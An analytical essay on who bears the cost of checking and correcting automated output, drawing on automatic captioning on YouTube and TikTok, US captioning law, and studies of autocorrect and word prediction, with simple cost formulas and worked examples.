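# Who bears the cost of correcting automation errors, and what that implies for AI deployment

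## What does it cost to correct a machine's errors, and who can end up paying?

Correction work is checking a machine's output for errors and fixing them. Any automated system that makes mistakes creates some of this work, whether it captions videos, takes dictation or drafts reports. Many such systems still save time after the corrections are counted, and some give people access to things they could not otherwise use. But the person who saves time is not always the one who corrects the errors.

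Automatic captions show the problem on a small scale. A draft of *How to Make Video and Audio Accessible*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web accessibility standards, gives the example of a cooking video in which the cook says to broil the dish for 4 to 5 minutes and not to preheat the oven. Speech recognition produces a caption that gives the time as 45 minutes and says the viewer "should know to preheat the oven". The example is an illustration, not a report of an accident. *How accessible are auto captions?*, from the consultancy Perkins Access, repeats it and adds that such a mistake could start a fire.

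The developer, meaning the organisation that builds the automated system, can improve the software in general but will probably never see the video with that caption. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, is better placed to fix it. Here the deployer is whoever publishes the video, and its staff can check the captions against the sound before release. Stanford's *Captions* standard requires a human to review and edit automatic captions before publication. A deployer can also hire someone to correct them. According to W3C's *Captions/Subtitles*, many organisations outsource their captions, partly because correcting even an automatic file is slow for people who seldom do it.

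If none of them does the work, it falls to the user, the person who operates the system or depends on its output. A hearing viewer can replay the sentence, but a deaf viewer has no sound to compare with the caption. As Perkins Access points out, the next caption may also appear before the viewer has worked out the last one. A viewer who has never cooked the dish won't realize that 45 minutes is far too long, and will burn the dinner. The people waiting to eat it are also affected, although they never saw the caption. Harm to third parties like these matters much more when the output is a medical note or a benefits decision.

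Checking cost is the time and effort spent deciding whether an output is right, and repair cost is the time and effort spent fixing an error after it is found. A leftover error is one that nobody catches, and it harms whoever relies on the output. Checking cost is the easiest to overlook because it arises even when the output is perfect. For example, *ACEM* (2026), a model for estimating the cost of software projects that use AI agents, computes the cost of human review from the number of checkpoints, their length and the reviewer's hourly cost. The error rate enters only in a separate term for rework.

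### Counting the minutes

Suppose a task takes M minutes by hand. With the tool, a person spends S minutes setting it up and V minutes checking the result. Let p be the chance that the output contains an error, d the chance that checking finds it, and R the minutes a repair takes. On average:

time with the tool = S + V + p × d × R

An error slips through with probability p × (1 − d). If each such error costs the people downstream H minutes, then:

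expected leftover harm = p × (1 − d) × H

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses nearly the same accounting. Measuring harm in minutes is convenient and works for a wrong figure that a colleague has to trace, but it works badly for an injury.

Suppose a task takes 20 minutes by hand. With a machine, set-up takes 2 minutes and checking the output takes 6. The output contains an error 30% of the time. Checking catches 80% of these errors, and each one caught takes 10 minutes to repair. Each error that gets through takes 60 minutes of someone else's time. On average, the user spends 2 + 6 + 2.4 = 10.4 minutes and saves 9.6, while others lose 3.6, for a net saving of 6 minutes.

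| Case | User spends | User saves | Others bear | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 2.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 minutes of checking | 10.4 | 9.6 | 3.6 | gains 6.0 |
| 15 minutes of checking, same errors found | 19.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 | loses 3.0 |

In the last row the output is simply harder to check, perhaps because it comes without sources. The user still comes out ahead, by 0.6 of a minute, and so has a reason to keep using a tool that costs everyone together 3 minutes per task. (If the extra nine minutes bought a more careful look, checking would find more. Under the search formula that Lijo uses, in which the chance of missing an error decays exponentially with checking time, d would rise to about 98%, and everyone together would roughly break even.)

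The top row is more troubling because users do best by skipping the check if nobody traces the error back to them. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use the same model to draft a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes without checking it. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is more productive, but somebody else loses an unknown amount of time because of the two wrong figures.

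In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result, and an employer with its own stake in success and failure. They prove that even a fully rational worker can gain from handing over the task while the employer loses. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a compilation of guidance for software designers, advises them to weigh a feature's benefit against the effort of correcting it, since people tend to drop a feature when doing the task themselves seems easier. This usual test misses the employer's loss because it compares the user's own minutes with M and leaves out any remaining harm to others.

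*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, applies a formula of this kind to measured values. Experienced professionals set tasks from their own occupations, and other professionals compared human and model results blind. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, and a grader needed 109 to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, produced its attempt about 90 times as fast as the expert. Graders rated that attempt better than the human's 39% of the time. If the expert reviews the attempt and redoes the whole task in the other 61% of cases, the speedup falls from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts instead, it is 1.39-fold.

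Those figures are pessimistic in assuming that every failed attempt is redone from scratch, since graders judged many of the losing attempts usable. When Lijo varied the repair time from zero to that of a full redo, the speed-up for a single attempt ranged from 3.56 down to 1.12. But the figures also assume that review misses nothing and, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes them too optimistic in that respect. Experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. Better models lower p, but as long as a person spends 109 minutes reviewing each 404-minute task, no model can make the work more than 3.7 times faster.

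People also make mistakes when working by hand, and a fair comparison has to subtract them. In the 20-minute example, errors get through in 6% of tasks. If a person working by hand would have left an error in 4%, the tool adds only 2 percentage points, and the extra harm to others is 1.2 minutes instead of the 3.6 given by the simple formula. If the tool also catches the worker's own mistakes, the difference can be negative. Lijo calculates a break-even figure by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. If work done by hand had no errors, the figure would be 9.6 / 0.06 = 160 minutes, so the tool would save time overall if an escaped error took less than that to correct. With the 4% rate, it is 480 minutes. This seems the most useful number to ask for when somebody quotes a time saving, because the listener can compare it with their own estimate of how long a mistake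 takes to correct.

Developers of speech recognition usually publish the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. The oven caption has two wrong words, two missing and one added against fourteen spoken, so its rate is 5/14, or 36%. This rate differs from p, which applies to a whole output. If every word had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a fourteen-word instruction would still contain an error about one time in four. The rate also doesn't reflect how an error changes the meaning. If the software had dropped only the word "not", the rate would be 7% and the instruction would be reversed.

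### When the work changes hands

Now suppose the firm gives its customers the tool and the task, which used to take an employee 20 minutes. Leaving aside the price of the software, the firm saves 20 minutes. The customer, who used to spend no time on the task, now spends 10.4 minutes. If the customer also relies on the result, as with a travel booking, the customer also bears the leftover 3.6 minutes, for a total of 14.

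That can still be worthwhile. Everyone together spends 6 minutes less, and the customer may get a lower price, or service at midnight. But the firm saves the same 20 minutes whether or not the combined time falls. If checking takes 15 minutes, the customer spends 23 minutes in total, and everyone together is worse off. The same is true if the customer, who does the task once a year, needs twice as long as the employee to check and repair, which brings the total to 22.4 minutes. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides an externality, and this is one economic reason why this work so readily moves from firms to customers.

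In practice, firms seldom save the whole 20 minutes. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024) studies retail technologies that pass tasks from frontline staff to other people. The staff took on supervising, enforcing rules and correcting errors, and had to smooth over hostile encounters when the technology fell short, so they did not simply get the time back.

### Why the work is hard to see

Hidden labor is work that a result needs but that nobody pays for, records or budgets for. In the standard reference, *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologists Star and Strauss argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see work through indicators such as "straining muscles, finished artifacts, a changed state of affairs", and the indicators change with the setting. According to a summary by the podcast Talking About Organizations, the product can be visible without the worker,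 the worker without the product, or both can be out of sight. Designers automating an office may plan only for the work they can see.

Correction work scores poorly on these indicators. Someone proofreading a caption file looks like anyone else sitting at a computer. A caption that a person has repaired is identical to one that the software got right, so good repairs make the software seem more accurate.

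Correction work resembles articulation work, which Geoffrey Bowker and Star describe in *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* as work that "gets things back on track in the face of the unexpected", and find among head nurses, secretaries and air traffic controllers. Correction work is narrower, because the unexpected thing is always a machine's output. Fox and colleagues' term "patchwork" is closer in meaning. It refers to the human effort that fills the gap between what people claim an AI system does and what it does in practice. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) reports that they developed the term by observing and interviewing workers at two waste-handling sites. *Pseudo-Automation* repeats their examples, in which a worker mops up the water that an automatic floor cleaner leaves behind, or nudges a bottle so that a recycling robot can pick it up.

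Correction work also differs from the low-paid labelling and rating, often called "ghost work", that goes into building AI systems. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a review of research on technology at work, treats ghost work as the concealed labor that enables AI and patchwork as the labor AI needs to function as promised. In a survey of 160 US data workers, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Ghostcrafting AI*, found exploitative wages and unreliable payment during eight months among platform workers in Bangladesh. Still, ghost workers are owed a wage, while a customer or colleague who corrects an output usually has nobody to bill. The two kinds of work sometimes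 overlap. For example, the union's report also mentions the hundreds of workers in India who remotely kept the checkout running at Amazon's supposedly automatic Go stores. These workers were in effect paid correctors whom shoppers didn't see.

The correction work that users do themselves is the least recorded. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university in 2025, 35 of whom used AI chatbots and similar tools. The students described a cycle in which a failure, such as an invented fact, alerted them to a risk, they adopted a routine to guard against it, such as verifying the tool's output, and then they found a reason to carry on until the next failure. Some of the pressure to keep using the tools came from outside, since refusing them meant falling behind colleagues who used them. Interviews with 36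 volunteers from one university can't establish how common this is, but they describe work that usage statistics leave out. A log of prompts counts each return to the tool as adoption and doesn't record the time a student spent checking the answer elsewhere.

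## Who corrects automatic captions?

Television captions in the United States began in 1972, when the station WGBH rebroadcast Julia Child's cooking programme *The French Chef* with captions that every viewer saw, according to Spina (2021), in *Video Accessibility*. Closed captions, which a viewer can switch on or off, followed in 1980. At first, anyone who wanted them needed separate equipment. A 1990 law then made manufacturers build the circuitry into every set of thirteen inches or more, which moved the cost of receiving captions from deaf viewers to everyone who bought a television.

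People were paid to write captions and typed nearly all of them, sometimes on a stenography machine. Early captioners simplified the dialogue to suit a lower reading level, and some researchers have argued that deaf people were then "so delighted to have captions" that they accepted almost anything. Expectations have since risen, and the norm is now verbatim text that is 99% accurate, which many commercial captioning firms offer.

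Emma Healey, who captioned Australian television from Toronto, told the podcast 99% Invisible (episode *Craptions*) that on a good day she finished about 40 minutes of video in an eight-hour shift, or 12 minutes of work for each minute on screen. She had to memorise most of a 75-page rulebook, got headaches, and earned roughly the minimum wage. So captioners bore some of the burden of good captions, but finding the errors was their job, and viewers received a finished product.

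Google added automatic captions to YouTube in November 2009. A deaf employee who had helped design YouTube's caption features announced the launch, calling it the most important milestone so far. The early captions were poor. Rikki Poynter, a deaf video maker, remembers watching a make-up video in which the captions showed "concealers" as "zebra". Years later, when the BBC introduced the actor Ncuti Gatwa as the new lead in *Doctor Who*, YouTube's captions turned his first name into a swear word.

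Google tells creators to "always review automatic captions" and edit any errors, which officially makes correction the uploader's job. Khalifa (2020), a caption user, agrees in *Technology is not responsible for the accuracy of automatic captions. You are!*, comparing the uploader to an editor who goes over a writer's draft. But YouTube publishes the captions without waiting for that review. Video makers in a 2022 study said that captions usually appeared four to eight hours after upload, and one complained of getting no notification. Unless uploaders keep checking, viewers see the uncorrected captions first.

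### How a deaf viewer repairs a caption

For *An Exploration of Captioning Practices and Challenges of Individual Content Creators* (2022), Li, Lu and colleagues interviewed 13 deaf or hard-of-hearing people who watch YouTube. All 13 said that most videos by individual creators had either no captions or captions too poor to help.

Viewers who rely on captions begin their correction work while looking for something to watch. YouTube's search can filter for videos that have captions, but not for caption quality. Viewers therefore open a video, switch the captions on and watch for a while to see whether they can follow it. Some look for "[CC]" in the title, because it suggests that the creator took care over the captions. One interviewee guessed that fewer than 1% of videos carry such a tag.

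Once the video is running, viewers repair captions mostly from context. Interviewees said they could usually guess the right word behind a spelling or grammar mistake. Eight of them found missing punctuation worse, because the end of one sentence can share a line with the start of the next and the reader has to work out where the break falls. Some also read lips, which is impossible when the speaker is a small head in the corner of a game stream or faces away from the camera. Viewers can also pause and replay, and Li and colleagues suggest that platforms could treat this as a sign that the caption at that point is bad.

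Another way is to ask someone who can hear. *Caption It in an Accessible Way That Is Also Enjoyable* (McDonnell, Eagle and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with nine people who rely on captions to use the short-video app TikTok. One has siblings who send her uncaptioned videos. When she reminds them that she is deaf, they apologise and explain what happens. This works, but it takes her time and theirs, and she gets only a summary of the video.

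These methods share a weakness. Without the sound, a viewer can mostly judge only whether a caption is plausible. "Zebra" in a video about concealer is obviously wrong, and a viewer who knows make-up may even work out the right word. The caption about 45 minutes in the oven doesn't look wrong. Viewers are therefore likely to catch absurd errors and miss plausible ones, which are often the ones that do harm.

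Names are hard for a different reason, which is that context seldom supplies them. One of the TikTok interviewees spent half a video puzzling over a single error that turned out to be the name of the video's subject. McDonnell and colleagues also cite earlier research in which readers' ability to spot and make sense of caption errors depended on their literacy. Flawed captions are therefore most harmful to deaf people who had little access to any language as children, and who may depend on captions as much as stronger readers do.

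Many viewers give up on poorly captioned videos or on asking for better captions. Six of Li and colleagues' 13 interviewees typically don't return to a video that lacked proper captions when they first saw it. Ten had tried leaving a comment for the creator, then switched to private messages or stopped asking. On large channels, their comments got lost among thousands of others. One woman stopped posting requests after other viewers accused her of wasting the creator's time. Sending a private message could require opening an account on another platform, and every interviewee called the process troublesome and useless.

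### Fixing other people's captions

Michael Lockrey, who is deaf, tried to make captions easier to correct with his website nomoreCRAPTIONS. Users could enter the link to any YouTube video up to two or three minutes long, edit its automatic captions without owning the video, and make the corrected version available on the site at once. In an interview, Amara's *YouTube Automatic Captions Need Work* (2015), Lockrey said this made it easy for "anyone" to fix the errors, but a footnote specified that he meant anyone who can hear, so the people who needed the tool most could not use it on their own. Lockrey worked on captions with his retired father, who had also lost a good deal of his hearing.

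Lockrey estimated that only about 5% of YouTube videos had good captions, because YouTube said that 25% had any and most of those were automatic. He wanted to make his site unnecessary. He wanted YouTube to stop publishing automatic captions and instead prompt uploaders to add their own, for example by asking them to caption the first 15 to 30 seconds while they waited for the upload to finish.

After a 2014 video about the things hearing people say to deaf people, Poynter asked other YouTubers to write captions themselves or pay a professional. Tyler Oakley, one of the site's stars, took up the cause in a video that has had more than 1.8 million views, and in 2016 Poynter launched the hashtag #NoMoreCraptions. The campaign had some effect. Li and colleagues collected 189 videos in which individual creators discussed captioning, and 68 of them dated from 2016, more than from any other year.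 But Poynter told 99% Invisible that many of the creators who had pledged to write captions later stopped.

Volunteers could also do the work through YouTube's community captions, which let viewers write captions for a video and submit them to its owner for approval. Li and colleagues surveyed 62 video makers, and about half of them used the feature (the paper gives both 46.8% and 56%). The captions took 16 to 24 hours on average. Channels with more than 1,000 subscribers waited 8 to 16 hours, and smaller ones waited one to three days. Among those who had never used the feature or had stopped, 78% complained that volunteers were hard to find and slow.

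Video owners still had to check the captions that volunteers typed, because some volunteers added jokes, advertising, commentary or racist remarks. Yet fewer than one in seven of the creators who used the feature checked the captions step by step, and most approved them unread for lack of time. According to 99% Invisible, YouTube ended the programme in 2020 because of the jokes and promotional material, although many deaf YouTubers liked it. One survey respondent, a video maker with a hearing impairment, could not easily caption her own speech. She had relied on volunteers or a paid service, so the end of the programme left her with only the paid service.

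YouTube now lets owners give chosen editors access to their captions, and lets viewers submit corrections on certain videos. Both options still require a person who can hear and is willing to work for the uploader.

### What captioning costs a video maker

Li and colleagues report that a trained captioner needs four to six times a video's length to caption it from scratch, and an untrained one six to eight times. Companies charged more than $8 a minute in 2014, and $1 to $5 in the videos the researchers later collected. The table applies their figures to a ten-minute video and gives the survey's average preference for each method on a scale from 1 to 5.

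| Method | What the video maker spends on ten minutes of video | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the captions personally | 60 to 80 minutes | 3.56 |
| Automatic captions, then editing | a wait of 4 to 8 hours, plus the editing | 3.50 |
| Volunteers | a wait of 16 to 24 hours, plus any checking | 3.10 |
| A captioning company | $10 to $50 | 2.02 |
| Automatic captions, unedited | nothing | 1.92 |

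The captioning method these creators liked least is the most common on YouTube. The survey included only people who had captioned their own videos, so its respondents were among the platform's more conscientious creators. Even among them, only four of the 62 considered video-making their main occupation, 34 had fewer than 1,000 subscribers, and 43.5% could not afford a captioning company. Most had to transcribe the whole video after filming because they worked from a rough outline and had no script to upload.

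One creator, a student with a strong accent, found editing the automatic draft slower than typing a transcript from scratch. Speech recognition creates this problem for some speakers far more than others. She also had coursework and a loan to repay. Another creator, who learned about captions only after uploading more than 100 videos, spent a month going back over them and published nothing new in that time.

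Caption errors do occasionally cost uploaders money. One uploader found that YouTube had marked a video as unsuitable for advertising because the automatic captions contained racist words he had never spoken, and he immediately stopped using automatic captions. Uploaders are much less likely to notice when a deaf viewer leaves after thirty seconds. Only 9.7% of the surveyed creators had learned from viewers' comments or messages that they should caption their videos.

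A large advantage of having uploaders correct captions is that the work needs doing only once. Suppose that editing the draft for a ten-minute video takes 40 minutes, and that each viewer who depends on the captions would otherwise lose 2 minutes puzzling them out. After 20 such viewers, the edit has saved as much time as it took. A channel with a million subscribers passes that number almost at once. A student's video with 150 views may never reach it, at least if we count only minutes and ignore the viewers who misunderstood or left. The case for expecting uploaders to do the work is therefore much stronger for big channels than for small ones.

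### Are flawed captions better than none?

YouTube has argued that a strict captioning requirement would make viewers lose access to some videos. When the journalist Linda Besner asked the company about making captions compulsory, a spokesperson gave the example of people filming the Arab Spring and asked, in Besner's paraphrase, whether anyone would really flag such a video for removal because it had no transcript. Scale is a further difficulty, because nobody is going to pay people to type captions for everything on YouTube. Howard Rosenblum, then head of the National Association of the Deaf, has sued or pressed many companies over captions, but he said that captioning the millions of minutes already on the site "staggers the imagination".

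Deaf viewers have also said that rough captions help them. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shiver and Wolfe, who interviewed 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and found that even machine captions with errors could help them understand a video. The TikTok interviewees mostly agreed. One said that since the app introduced automatic captions in 2021, "almost all videos are accessible". Another said that the captions give "a broad spectrum" of what people are saying without the full context. They called the captions passable but still preferred a human captioner's. All nine interviewees used TikTok at least weekly, so the sample excluded anyone who had left the app because of bad captions.

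Lockrey replied that automatic captions gave him no access at all. The interviewer at Amara added that they can do harm, because creators see them and conclude that the job is done. Khalifa describes a more irritating version, in which creators tell him that YouTube captions are inaccurate anyway and so not worth the bother. He accepts the automatic draft as a head start but objects to people who leave it as it is, and he asks whether they would publish a book with a third of its words wrong.

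Much of this dispute depends on what the uploader would have done without the software. A deaf viewer gains from almost any draft that is not actively misleading if the uploader would otherwise have done nothing, but loses if the uploader would have written captions or paid for them. There is little evidence on this. YouTube says that the number of videos with manual captions rose by 30% from 2020 to 2021, which is hard to reconcile with software replacing manual captions wholesale, but the company did not say what share of all videos had them. The creators who dropped out of Poynter's campaign seem to have done so because of the time and money captioning required, which would have been obstacles without the software too.

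Some of the harm doesn't depend on who corrects the captions. When a filter counts an unedited automatic draft as "captioned", viewers have to check its quality. Two of Li and colleagues' interviewees wanted YouTube to show how good a video's captions are likely to be, and the researchers suggest collecting ratings from viewers who switch captions on. Either change would reduce the checking viewers have to do, even if speech recognition didn't improve.

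Automatic captions have become much more accurate. Khalifa quoted research that put their accuracy at 60% to 80% in 2020. A few years later, 99% Invisible cited an estimate of about 70% from the University of Minnesota Duluth, though YouTube would not give the programme its own numbers. In the same episode, Rosenblum said that five years earlier he would have dismissed speech recognition altogether, and that its progress had shocked him. Poynter said that it now gets English dialogue mostly right, but she still found automatic captions hard to read because they appeared one word at a time. They also left out sounds such as rain.

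At 145 words a minute, which McDonnell and colleagues cite as the most readable speed, a ten-minute video contains 1,450 words. About 435 of them are wrong at 70% accuracy, 145 at 90%, and 15 at 99%. Viewers have to reconstruct the talk from fragments when accuracy is 70%. Most will follow it easily at 99%, but they also have less reason to suspect an error in any particular line.

The TikTok study gives the best count of the caption errors viewers encounter on a recent platform. McDonnell and colleagues examined 300 videos from early 2023 whose makers had embedded captions permanently in the picture. Half were aimed at a general audience and half concerned deafness or disability. They found at least one error in 59 videos, or 19.7%. Among the videos with errors that they could still score, the average word error rate was 7.9%, ranging from 0.5% to 35.7%. The disability-related videos had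 errors more often than the general ones (24.0% against 15.3%), which is surprising if their makers care about access.

A person chose to include those captions and may have edited them, so the study's results reflect both the software and any human corrections. The study also left out the captions that TikTok generates automatically and viewers switch on. All of these figures describe software from 2020 to 2023, before the speech models of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to how many caption errors a new video will contain.

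### What US rules require, and of whom

The rules are strictest for television. In 1997 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, gave the main responsibility for captions to distributors, meaning television stations and cable or satellite operators. In 2014 it added quality standards for accuracy, timing, completeness and placement on the screen. In 2016 it extended the duty to programmers, the companies that supply the shows, and divided responsibility for quality between them and the distributors. A provider can win an exemption by showing that captions would be economically burdensome, which leaves deaf viewers without them.

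The standards predate the wide use of speech recognition on live programmes. In 2019 the National Association of the Deaf and other groups petitioned the FCC about this, asking for an inquiry among other steps (Kirby and Stewart, 2019, *FCC Seeks Comment on Petition Filed Pertaining To Live Closed Captioning*). The FCC invited comments but does not appear to have ruled on the petition.

The FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (August 2026) will exempt thousands of people who make programmes for local public-access channels from registering or certifying their captioning if the channel's administrator does it for them. It will also end cable operators' duty to use "best efforts" to obtain quality certificates from their suppliers. The order does not change anyone's obligation to provide captions, and the FCC concluded that quality would not suffer. Deaf and disability groups supported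 the exemption for public-access channels, but had warned in 2017 of "unintended consequences for caption quality".

Online video came under a different law, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, largely through lawsuits. Rosenblum estimates that perhaps 10% of Netflix's streams had captions when the company moved from DVDs to streaming in 2007. The National Association of the Deaf sued Netflix in 2011. Netflix argued that the ADA covers places and that a website is not a place, but the judge accepted that the law applied, and Netflix agreed to caption its whole streaming library within four years. Hulu and Amazon then accepted similar terms. The association sued Harvard and MIT in 2015 over their free online courses, and both universities later settled and agreed to caption their online material. Spina credits the three suits with significantly advancing online captioning. In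 each case the video's publisher took on a burden that its deaf viewers had borne.

A 2024 Justice Department rule was meant to do the same for state and local government, including public universities, schools, courts and hospitals. It adopts the web accessibility standard WCAG 2.1 at level AA, which requires captions on both recorded and live video. Bodies serving 50,000 people or more were to comply from 24 April 2026. Four days before that date, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline to 26 April 2027. Smaller bodies and special districts now have until 26 April 2028. According to Disability Scoop's *Trump Administration Sued Over Delay Of Accessibility Rules* (2026), the health department has also put off a parallel rule for the hospitals, doctors and social services it funds, from May 2026 to May 2027.

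One reason the Justice Department gives for the extra year is that technology has not taken over as much of the work as it expected. It says generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", so public bodies need staff to do it by hand, and they are short of staff. This claim covers web content in general, and the department does not test it on captions. The department also concedes that during the extra year a disabled person may have to ask for an accessible version of a document and wait for it, so the delay saves staff time but takes up some of that person's.

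The rule could still change. The department said in 2025 that it might look for ways to make the rule "less costly", according to LFLegal's *Now There’s a Lawsuit* (2026). It may revise the substance as well as the dates, according to *Deadlines to Comply with ADA Web Accessibility Requirements Extended by One Year* (2026), on the University of North Carolina law blog Coates' Canons. Disability advocates sued in May 2026 to undo the delay. The case was still open on 10 November, and by then the National Federation of the Blind had asked for summary judgment, according to Accessibility.com's *Title II Accessibility* (2026). The ADA's general ban on excluding disabled people from public services applies throughout, so a deaf resident can already complain about a council meeting posted without usable captions, though the two sides have more to dispute without the technical rule.

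Almost none of this applies to video made by ordinary people. The statute behind the FCC's rules expressly excludes "consumer-generated media". Rosenblum doubts the ADA covers YouTube, and his association has said it does not plan to sue. YouTube has no plans to require human captions. McDonnell and colleagues found that the few attempts to regulate user-made video had not spread widely, and several of their interviewees wanted clearer guidelines for TikTok, ideally built into creators' tools.

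Responsibility for correcting captions depends on who publishes the video, even on the same website. If a state university posts a lecture on YouTube, the university is responsible for its captions. If one of its students posts a tutorial on the same subject, neither the student nor YouTube has to correct the captions, so a deaf classmate who wants to follow it has to fix them or find a hearing person to help.

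## Do autocorrect and word prediction save more work than they cause?

Autocorrect replaces a typed word with one that the software scores as more likely. Word prediction offers whole words to choose from while the typist is still spelling one. Both are easier on people than flawed captions, because the typist knows what the text should say, can see the result on the screen, and gets most of the benefit. Researchers have also timed typing to fractions of a second, so it is possible to measure how much of the promised time saving remains after corrections.

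### How the software picks a replacement

Microsoft Word gained automatic correction in 1993. It used a list of common typing errors, so that "teh" became "the", and users could add their own entries. Such a list seldom does harm, since hardly anybody means to type "teh". For errors not on the list, software can compare the typed letters with a dictionary. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Tge" is one substitution away from "the".

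Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020), in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards*, built a simple autocorrect system for an experiment. If a typed word looked misspelled, the software replaced it with the most likely word that was fewer than three edits away in a dictionary of 40,000 common words. This cut-off works as a confidence threshold, and loosening it would fix worse typos but also overwrite more words that the typist meant. When a participant typed "sholid" for "should", the system produced "solid" because it is one edit away, while "should" is two.

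Apple's first iPhone, in 2007, put autocorrect on a glass keyboard, where a fingertip easily lands on the wrong letter. Phone keyboards therefore came to use the position of each touch as well as the letters. Roughly, they score each candidate word as:

score = P(touches | word) × P(word | preceding words)

The first factor measures how well the touches fit the word's keys. The second, from a language model, measures how likely the word is in that context. The keyboard also scores the letters exactly as typed, and replaces them only if another word scores higher by a set margin. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues at Google, 2017) describes a single decoder that handles literal typing, correction, completion and next-word prediction.

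A language model corrects many badly aimed touches, but it can also replace a correctly typed letter with a wrong one. *Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (2024) describes this problem and a partial remedy, which is to rule out distant keys when a touch lands near the centre of a key. This can cut the candidates from 28 keys to 7.

### What a wrong replacement costs

Phone typists have to watch the keys because glass gives their fingers no feedback. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit et al., 2019) explains that they must look up at the text to find a mistake and then back down to fix it. A typo such as "tge" stands out when they look up, and if they miss it, the reader will still understand it. A spellchecker won't underline a wrong word that is spelled correctly, such as "solid", and the reader may think the writer meant it.

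Alharbi and colleagues analysed typing by 150 people who each copied 30 short phrases on their own Android phones. The software made 1,238 replacements, of which 93% were right. Repairing a wrong replacement took 5.5 seconds on average, while repairing ordinary typing errors took 2.7 seconds per phrase that needed it. Participants immediately undid 30% of the wrong replacements by backspacing. They left 36% in place, either because they hadn't noticed or didn't care.

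The totals still favour autocorrect, with about 1,150 right replacements and 87 wrong ones. If each right one saved the typist 2.7 seconds of repair, the group saved roughly 3,100 seconds and spent about 300 fixing the wrong ones. This overstates the gain, because people would have left some of the typos that autocorrect fixed. About 31 wrong words also stayed in the text, or one in every 145 phrases.

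The saving is harder to find in typing speed, where Alharbi and colleagues found no significant difference between phrases with and without a replacement. (The paper reports a test statistic of 5.15 and a p-value of .61, which are consistent only if the statistic was 0.515.) That result is more favorable to autocorrect than it looks, because phrases with a replacement usually contained a typing error, and phrases that people corrected by hand were significantly slower.

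Palin and colleagues had far more data, from 37,370 volunteers who each copied 15 sentences on their phones on a typing-test website between September 2018 and January 2019. They averaged 36.2 words a minute. People who used autocorrect and no other aid averaged 43.4, while people with no aid averaged 34.8. But the volunteers weren't assigned to these groups, so the gap may reflect practised typists being likelier to leave autocorrect on and ignore the suggestions. In a subsample of 1,475 people chosen to resemble the US population, the gap shrank to 3.5 words a minute (46.1 against 42.6) and was not statistically significant.

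People seem reluctant to type faster and less carefully when autocorrect becomes more accurate, even though it should let them. *The Limits of Expert Text Entry Speed* starts from user studies in which typists kept avoiding errors that autocorrect would have fixed, and models the effect at different levels of accuracy. The model simulates expert typists and is not an experiment, but it suggests that better software increases typing speed by less than its accuracy alone would allow. Typists who have learned not to rely on autocorrect keep typing cautiously, and so more slowly, even after its errors have become rare.

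### Fewer keystrokes are not always less time

Word prediction began as an aid for people with motor disabilities. Those who cannot speak intelligibly may type into a device that speaks for them, often at fewer than 10 words a minute, compared with 130 to 200 for ordinary speech. If each key press takes seconds, a list that offers the whole word after two letters seems an obvious way to save time.

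In the 1990s the rehabilitation engineers Heidi Koester and Simon Levine tested word prediction on people with spinal cord injuries and people without motor impairments, who typed with a head stick or a hand splint. Some participants read the list of predicted words after every key press, and others waited until they had typed two letters. The people without impairments typed moderately faster with prediction, but the people with spinal cord injuries, who had been expert at typing letter by letter, slowed drastically to the speed of the novices.

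Engineers had reason to expect better results. *Validation of a keystroke-level model for a text entry system* (Levine and Koester, 1994) predicted the improvement from a model of the time a person needs for each step. When the model's values were set without using data on the participants' own performance, its predictions differed from the measured improvement by 11 percentage points for people without impairments and 53 points for people with spinal cord injuries.

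The reason is that a prediction has to be read before anyone can choose it, and people read the list even when the word they want isn't there. This is a checking cost, and it makes every key press slower. Let s be the share of keystrokes that prediction saves, k₀ the seconds per keystroke without it and k₁ the seconds per keystroke with it. Then:

time with prediction ÷ time without = (1 − s) × k₁ ÷ k₀

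In *Word Prediction and Communication Rate in AAC*, Trnka, McCaw and colleagues slowed 28 people without disabilities to the pace of many disabled typists by making an on-screen keyboard ignore input for 1.5 seconds after each press. Each keystroke took 2.26 seconds without prediction, 2.59 with a basic list of predicted words and 2.95 with an advanced list that used the two preceding words. The basic list saved 19.8% of keystrokes and the advanced list saved 52.1%. Multiplying the share of keystrokes that remained by the relative time per keystroke gives time ratios of 0.92 and 0.63, or speed gains of 9% and about 60%. The measured gains were 9% and 59%. The advanced list needed to save only 23% of keystrokes to make up for the extra time each one took.

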